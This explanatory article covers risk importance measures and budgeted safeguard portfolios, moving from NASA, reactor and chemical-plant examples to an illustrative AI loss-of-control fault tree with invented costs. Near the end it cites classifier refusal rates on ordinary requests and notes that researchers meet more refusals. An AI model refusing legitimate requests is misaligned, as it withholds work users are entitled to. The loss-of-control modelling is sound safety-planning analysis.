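- The total effect is the part of the full increase that disappears when that input stays at its old value and all the others go up.

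The difference between the two is what the input contributes through interactions with the other inputs. The whole calculation took 788 model runs and a few seconds on a personal computer.

A single cut set shows why the two numbers can differ so much. If it has two events and both become three times as likely, its probability rises to nine times the old value, an increase of eight times that value. Tripling the probability of only one event adds twice the old value, so the separate effects add up to four times the old value, half of the real increase. With three events, the separate effects add up to six times the old value and the real increase is 26 times.

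The lunar model has the same pattern on a larger scale. These are the three inputs with the largest total effects, as shares of the full increase in risk:

| Event | Separate effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 0.34% | 34.5% |
| 143 | 0.6% | 33% |
| 374 | 16.8% | 16.8% |

Changing one event at a time would rank event 374 first. But keeping event 374 at its old value would prevent about 17% of the increase, while doing the same for event 152 would prevent twice as much. Interactions made up more than 10% of the total effect for 342 of the 393 inputs. The total effects add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every input involved.

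Borgonovo and Smith also grouped the inputs into 15 spacecraft systems, which left few enough combinations (32,768) to run them all in about an hour. The interaction between systems 2 and 3 contributed most to the increase in risk. System 3 had little effect by itself, but its total effect, including interactions, was about 35%. Interactions among three or more systems were insignificant. Keeping either system 2 or system 3 from getting worse would therefore remove the largest source of added risk.

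Readers can't check some of these results because Borgonovo and Smith withhold the names of the events and the size of the risk increase to protect NASA's privacy. They give every number for a small example unrelated to space, a formula with four probabilities. The separate effects of the four changes add up to 125% of the actual change when every probability rises by 0.1, and to 90% when every probability falls by 0.1.

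They tried smaller and smaller changes and found that interactions in the lunar model were negligible only if probabilities changed by less than about 0.004 on average. That figure applies to one model, but AI developers would usually consider much larger changes. In the June 2026 preprint on loss of control, for example, halving the failure probability of compute controls lowers it by 0.2.

### A measure that adds up for groups

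For small changes, analysts have a measure that does add up. Borgonovo and Apostolakis introduced the differential importance measure (DIM) in 2001. It is an event's share of the total change in risk when several probabilities change slightly. If Bᵢ is the Birnbaum importance of event i and dᵢ is the small change in its probability, then

DIMᵢ = Bᵢdᵢ / (B₁d₁ + B₂d₂ + … + Bₙdₙ)

The DIM of a group of events is the sum of their individual DIMs. If the probabilities of events i and j change by small amounts dᵢ and dⱼ, the risk changes by Bᵢdᵢ + Bⱼdⱼ, because any further term contains the product dᵢdⱼ, which is negligible. Dividing by the denominator of DIM, which is the same for every event, gives DIMᵢ + DIMⱼ. The same argument works for a group of any size, and the DIMs of all the events add up to one.

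DIM's ranking depends on the relative sizes of the probability changes. If every probability changes by the same absolute amount, dᵢ cancels and DIM becomes Bᵢ divided by the sum of all the Birnbaum importances, so it ranks events in Birnbaum order. If every probability changes by the same percentage, dᵢ is proportional to pᵢ, so the numerator is proportional to pᵢBᵢ. As shown in the first section, pᵢBᵢ equals PB − P0, which is FV times the total risk, so DIM ranks events in FV order.

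For the two pumps and the valve, the two versions give very different results.

| Event | DIM, equal absolute changes | DIM, equal percentage changes |
|---|---|---|
| A (pump 1 fails) | 15.5% | 40.1% |
| B (pump 2 fails) | 7.8% | 40.1% |
| C (valve fails closed) | 76.7% | 19.8% |
| Both pumps | 23.3% | 80.2% |

Unlike DIM, FV is not additive. The two pumps' FVs add up to 1.33, although a share of the risk cannot exceed 1, and making both pumps perfect removes no more risk than making one perfect. DIM therefore addresses part of the advisory committee's complaint that reactor operators measured components one at a time and then made decisions about groups. It does so only for small changes, whereas NEI's test for low-ranked components multiplies their failure probabilities by three to five.

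For the two pumps, adding the separate risk reductions overstates the combined reduction, and the error grows with the size of the cuts. If both failure probabilities are cut by 1%, the combined reduction is 0.5% smaller than the sum. The shortfall is 5% for 10% cuts and 25% when both probabilities are halved.

### How two improvements overlap

Joint importance measures this shortfall for a pair of events. It is the mixed second difference of the risk:

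J = P(both certain) − P(only the first certain) − P(only the second certain) + P(neither)

Each term treats each of the two events as either certain or impossible and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. Borgonovo and Smith note that specialists usually attribute the measure to Hong and Lie (1993) and Armstrong (1995). If the events are independent and their probabilities change by d₁ and d₂, the total change in risk differs from the sum of the changes in risk that each would cause alone by exactly J × d₁ × d₂.

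In a system with only two events, the joint importance J is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if both must happen to cause the harm, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either is enough. Joint importance is therefore positive for events that always appear together in cut sets and negative for events that appear only in different ones. It can have either sign for a pair that shares one cut set and also appears separately in others.

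For the two pumps, J is 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.99. Halving their failure probabilities changes them by −0.05 and −0.1, so the risk ends up 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00495 higher than the separate savings imply. Halving either one alone lowers the risk by 0.0099, but halving both lowers it by 0.01485 instead of 0.0198, because improving one pump reduces how often the other is needed.

For pump 1 and the valve, J is 1 − 0.2 − 1 + 0 = −0.2. Halving both failure probabilities reduces the top-event probability by 0.00005 more than the sum of the reductions from halving each alone, because a better pump doesn't help when the valve is stuck, and the valve now sticks less often. Adding up cut-set probabilities, as the preprint does, ignores this tiny gain and gives J a value of zero for events with no cut set in common.

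A positive J also means that weakening two safeguards together raises the risk by more than the sum of the increases from weakening each one alone. For example, if a company weakens two filters that guard the same account, a reviewer who approved each change separately could miss most of the increase in risk.

### Optimizing the whole set

None of these measures includes cost. To include it, an analyst can list each possible improvement's price and effect on failure probabilities, then search for the affordable combination, or portfolio, that leaves the least risk. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, did this for the airlock of a Canadian-designed CANDU reactor. The airlock keeps the pressure inside the reactor vault lower than outside so that contaminated air cannot escape.

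The team's slides from March 2017, *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization*, list nine basic events, including failures of a valve, the doors, the seals and a tank. The valve fails one time in 10,000, and the operator has three options for improving it:

| Option for the valve | Cost per year (units) | Failure probability divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration test | 30 | 10 |
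| Sensor | 40 | 100 |
| Both | 60 | 10,000 |

Buying the test and the sensor together costs less than buying them separately, and it leaves a tenth of the failures that multiplying their separate effects would predict. The test removes the most failures per unit of cost (90% for 30 units, compared with 99% for 40 units for the sensor), but it leaves ten times as many failures as the sensor. Whether the sensor is worth the extra 10 units depends on what else they could buy.

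Mancuso and colleagues compared this search with the usual procedure, in which experts find the component with the highest RRW, improve it, recalculate and repeat until the money runs out. The valve had the highest RRW at first, but the experts could not tell from RRW which improvement to choose for it. The tank came next, and its only available improvement was very expensive, so several cheap improvements elsewhere might have reduced the risk more. At the third step the valve and the doors both needed attention, and RRW did not indicate how to divide a limited budget between them. At the fourth step the valve needed attention again, and the experts had to guess whether a second improvement would work as well alongside the first as on its own.

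Mancuso and colleagues report that their method left considerably less risk than choosing by importance measures at several levels of spending. The size of the advantage depends partly on how an analyst simulates the expert's choice at each of these steps, since a lucky choice would narrow it. But their method cannot do worse in the same model, because it considers every affordable combination and choosing by importance measures tries only some of them.

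*Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios* (Mancuso et al., 2019) later applied the method to a 2006 accident at a factory in Bellwood, Illinois, where a vapour cloud caught fire and killed one person. The study considered 18 possible improvements with illustrative costs, which form 262,144 combinations. A laptop found the best combinations in about a minute, but the search could take a long time with more than 40 improvements.

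The harm in this model develops over time, so one combination of improvements can be better in the first moments of an accident and another better later. With a budget of €600,000, three combinations remained that no other affordable combination could match at every moment. All three included the same improvements to five of the seven components and differed only on a valve and the alarm. Mancuso and colleagues define an improvement's core index as the share of the remaining combinations that include it. If the core index is one, every remaining combination includes the improvement, so the operator can buy it before choosing among them.

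### Four AI safeguards and a budget of 4

The June 2026 preprint on loss of control doesn't give costs for safeguards, so the costs below are invented. Each purchase halves the failure probability of one safeguard. The total risk starts at 12.4% and, as in the preprint, is the sum of the probabilities of the six paths.

| Safeguard | Cost | Saving alone (percentage points) | Saving per unit of cost |
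|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| International governance | 2 | 2.23 | 1.11 |
| Alignment techniques | 3 | 2.90 | 0.97 |
| Compute controls | 3 | 2.89 | 0.96 |

With a budget of 4, the best choice is to buy alignment techniques and access control, which uses the whole budget and lowers the risk to 8.3%. A planner who buys safeguards in order of risk reduction per unit of cost would choose access control and governance instead. Those use 3 units and lower the risk to only 9.6%, and the last unit goes unspent because no safeguard costs 1. Only eight of the 16 possible combinations cost 4 or less, so the planner can compare them all by hand.

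The ranked list fails partly because two of its choices overlap. Governance and access control both protect the path for malicious misuse, which has no other safeguard. Their separate reductions in risk add up to 3.5 points, but together they reduce it by only 2.8. Joint importance gives the difference. With both safeguards certain to fail, misuse leads to a loss of control whenever the threat arises, so J is 0.10, and 0.10 × 0.275 × 0.225 is about 0.006, or 0.6 points. Alignment techniques and access control share no path, so their reductions add up in full.

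The rest of the difference comes from the unspent unit of budget. Even without the overlap, access control and governance would have left a risk of 9.0%, 0.7 points above the best combination.

The planner could instead recalculate after each purchase. Once access control is better, governance lowers the risk by only 0.80 points per unit, so the planner buys alignment techniques next and reaches the best combination. With a budget of 5, however, a planner following the same procedure buys access control and alignment techniques and cannot use the remaining unit. The risk stays at 8.3%, while buying alignment techniques and governance would have lowered it to 7.3%.

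The table compares the best combination at each budget with the list that the planner ranked once, skipping anything unaffordable.

| Budget | Best combination | Risk | Risk with the ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | alignment | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 4 | alignment, access | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| 5 | alignment, governance | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| 6 | alignment, governance, access | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7 | alignment, compute, access | 5.8% | 6.7% |
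| 8 | alignment, compute, governance | 5.3% | 6.7% |

Governance enters the best combination at a budget of 5, leaves it at 7 and returns at 8. Access control also enters and leaves as the budget grows. A planner who buys strictly in the order of a list cannot reproduce these changes, because a larger budget then only adds items. The changes also create a problem when money arrives in stages. A planner who spends 4 units on the best combination this year has bought access control. If 1 more unit arrives next year, the planner still cannot afford governance, which would take a sixth unit.

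The choice at a budget of 4 is not very sensitive to the invented costs. If alignment techniques cost 4 instead of 3, compute controls would take their place and the risk would still be 8.3%. Governance would enter the best combination only if it cost 1 instead of 2. Planners can often make a choice like this with rough prices, as long as they know which price changes would alter it.

The structure of the tree matters more. If all six threats are present, the exact risk is 53.6%, and the best purchase for 4 units is compute controls with access control, which lowers the risk to 37.5%. Alignment techniques with access control would leave 38.9%, and governance with access control 40.8%. Access control is in the best combination under both readings of the tree, so it is the safest purchase here, although it ranks only sixth by FV. All of these results assume the threats stay fixed, and misusers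 who adapt could make the risk reduction on the misuse path smaller.

### When a ranked list is good enough

A ranked list works well if each purchase is small compared with the budget, so that little money is left over, and if the improvements are small or protect different paths, so that their benefits add up. It also works when one event accounts for nearly all of the risk, as in Weglian's example with an FV of 0.99, because any sensible method would choose that event first unless improving it were very expensive.

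In the budget example, a list in FV order that ignores costs does better than the list that accounts for them. A planner who starts with alignment techniques, works down the list and skips anything unaffordable gets the best combination at every budget from 1 to 9 except 6, where the remaining risk is 7.1% instead of 6.7%. The planner loses little by ignoring the invented costs because they are nearly proportional to the risk reductions, and the large purchases leave less money unspent. If prices differed by a factor of ten, ignoring them would be a serious mistake.

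A planner can also calculate how much a full search could gain before starting one. Suppose the savings added up and the leftover unit could buy a third of the improvement to alignment techniques. The total saving would be 1.24 + 2.23 + 0.97 = 4.43 points, which would leave a risk of 8.0%. No real combination that costs 4 can leave a lower risk, because when the risk is a sum of paths, improvements on a shared path never save more than the sum of their separate savings. The ranked list leaves a risk of 9.6%, well above this limit, so a search is worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 8.3%, further searching could gain at most 0.3 points.

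With only a few safeguards, a planner can check every combination. The 11 safeguards in the preprint form 2,048 combinations, which a computer can test almost instantly. Forty safeguards would form about a trillion, so a planner would need either a ranked list or a program that rules out groups of combinations without testing each one.

Uncertain probabilities make it harder to find a single best combination of safeguards, but planners may still be able to agree on priorities. Losoi (2013) studied how to choose risk reductions with fault trees in a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University, *Optimaaliset riskinalentamisportfoliot vikapuuanalyysissä*. Using ranges of probabilities, Losoi found 97 sets of ten components that might be best, but some components were still clearly high priorities and others clearly low.

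### What AI safeguards cost

Mancuso and colleagues list as a limitation that their method requires knowing each safeguard's cost and effect in advance, and they suggest using ranges where exact figures are missing. AI developers have published a few figures on how much computing safeguards add and how many requests they cause models to refuse, mostly for classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests. For the next version, in early 2026, Anthropic reported about 1% more computing and a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000 requests.

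These figures are in different units, and a refused request burdens the user more than the developer. An average over all traffic also hides differences between users, since a chemistry or biology researcher will meet far more refusals than someone who uses the model to write letters. The portfolio method accepts several limits at once, so a planner does not have to convert everything into money. A developer could set one limit for computing, another for refusals in general and a third for refusals of legitimate biology questions, then search for the combination of safeguards that leaves the least risk within all three.

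Knowing a safeguard's burden helps a planner only if its benefit is also known. Anthropic's retraining test, described earlier, is a rare example that measured both the rise in false alarms and the drop in successful attacks. There seem to be no comparable pairs of figures for alignment techniques, compute controls or international governance. For the last two, much of the burden would fall on companies and governments other than the one making the decision.

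Prices can also change much faster than the structure of a tree. In the tree for Anthropic's safeguards, halving the failure probability of the classifiers reduces risk as much as halving that of account enforcement, so the cheaper option is the better purchase. If halving the classifiers' failures meant running a second classifier of the same size, a developer might reject the idea when it required 24% more computing and accept it a year later when it required only 1% more, even though no failure probability in the tree had changed.
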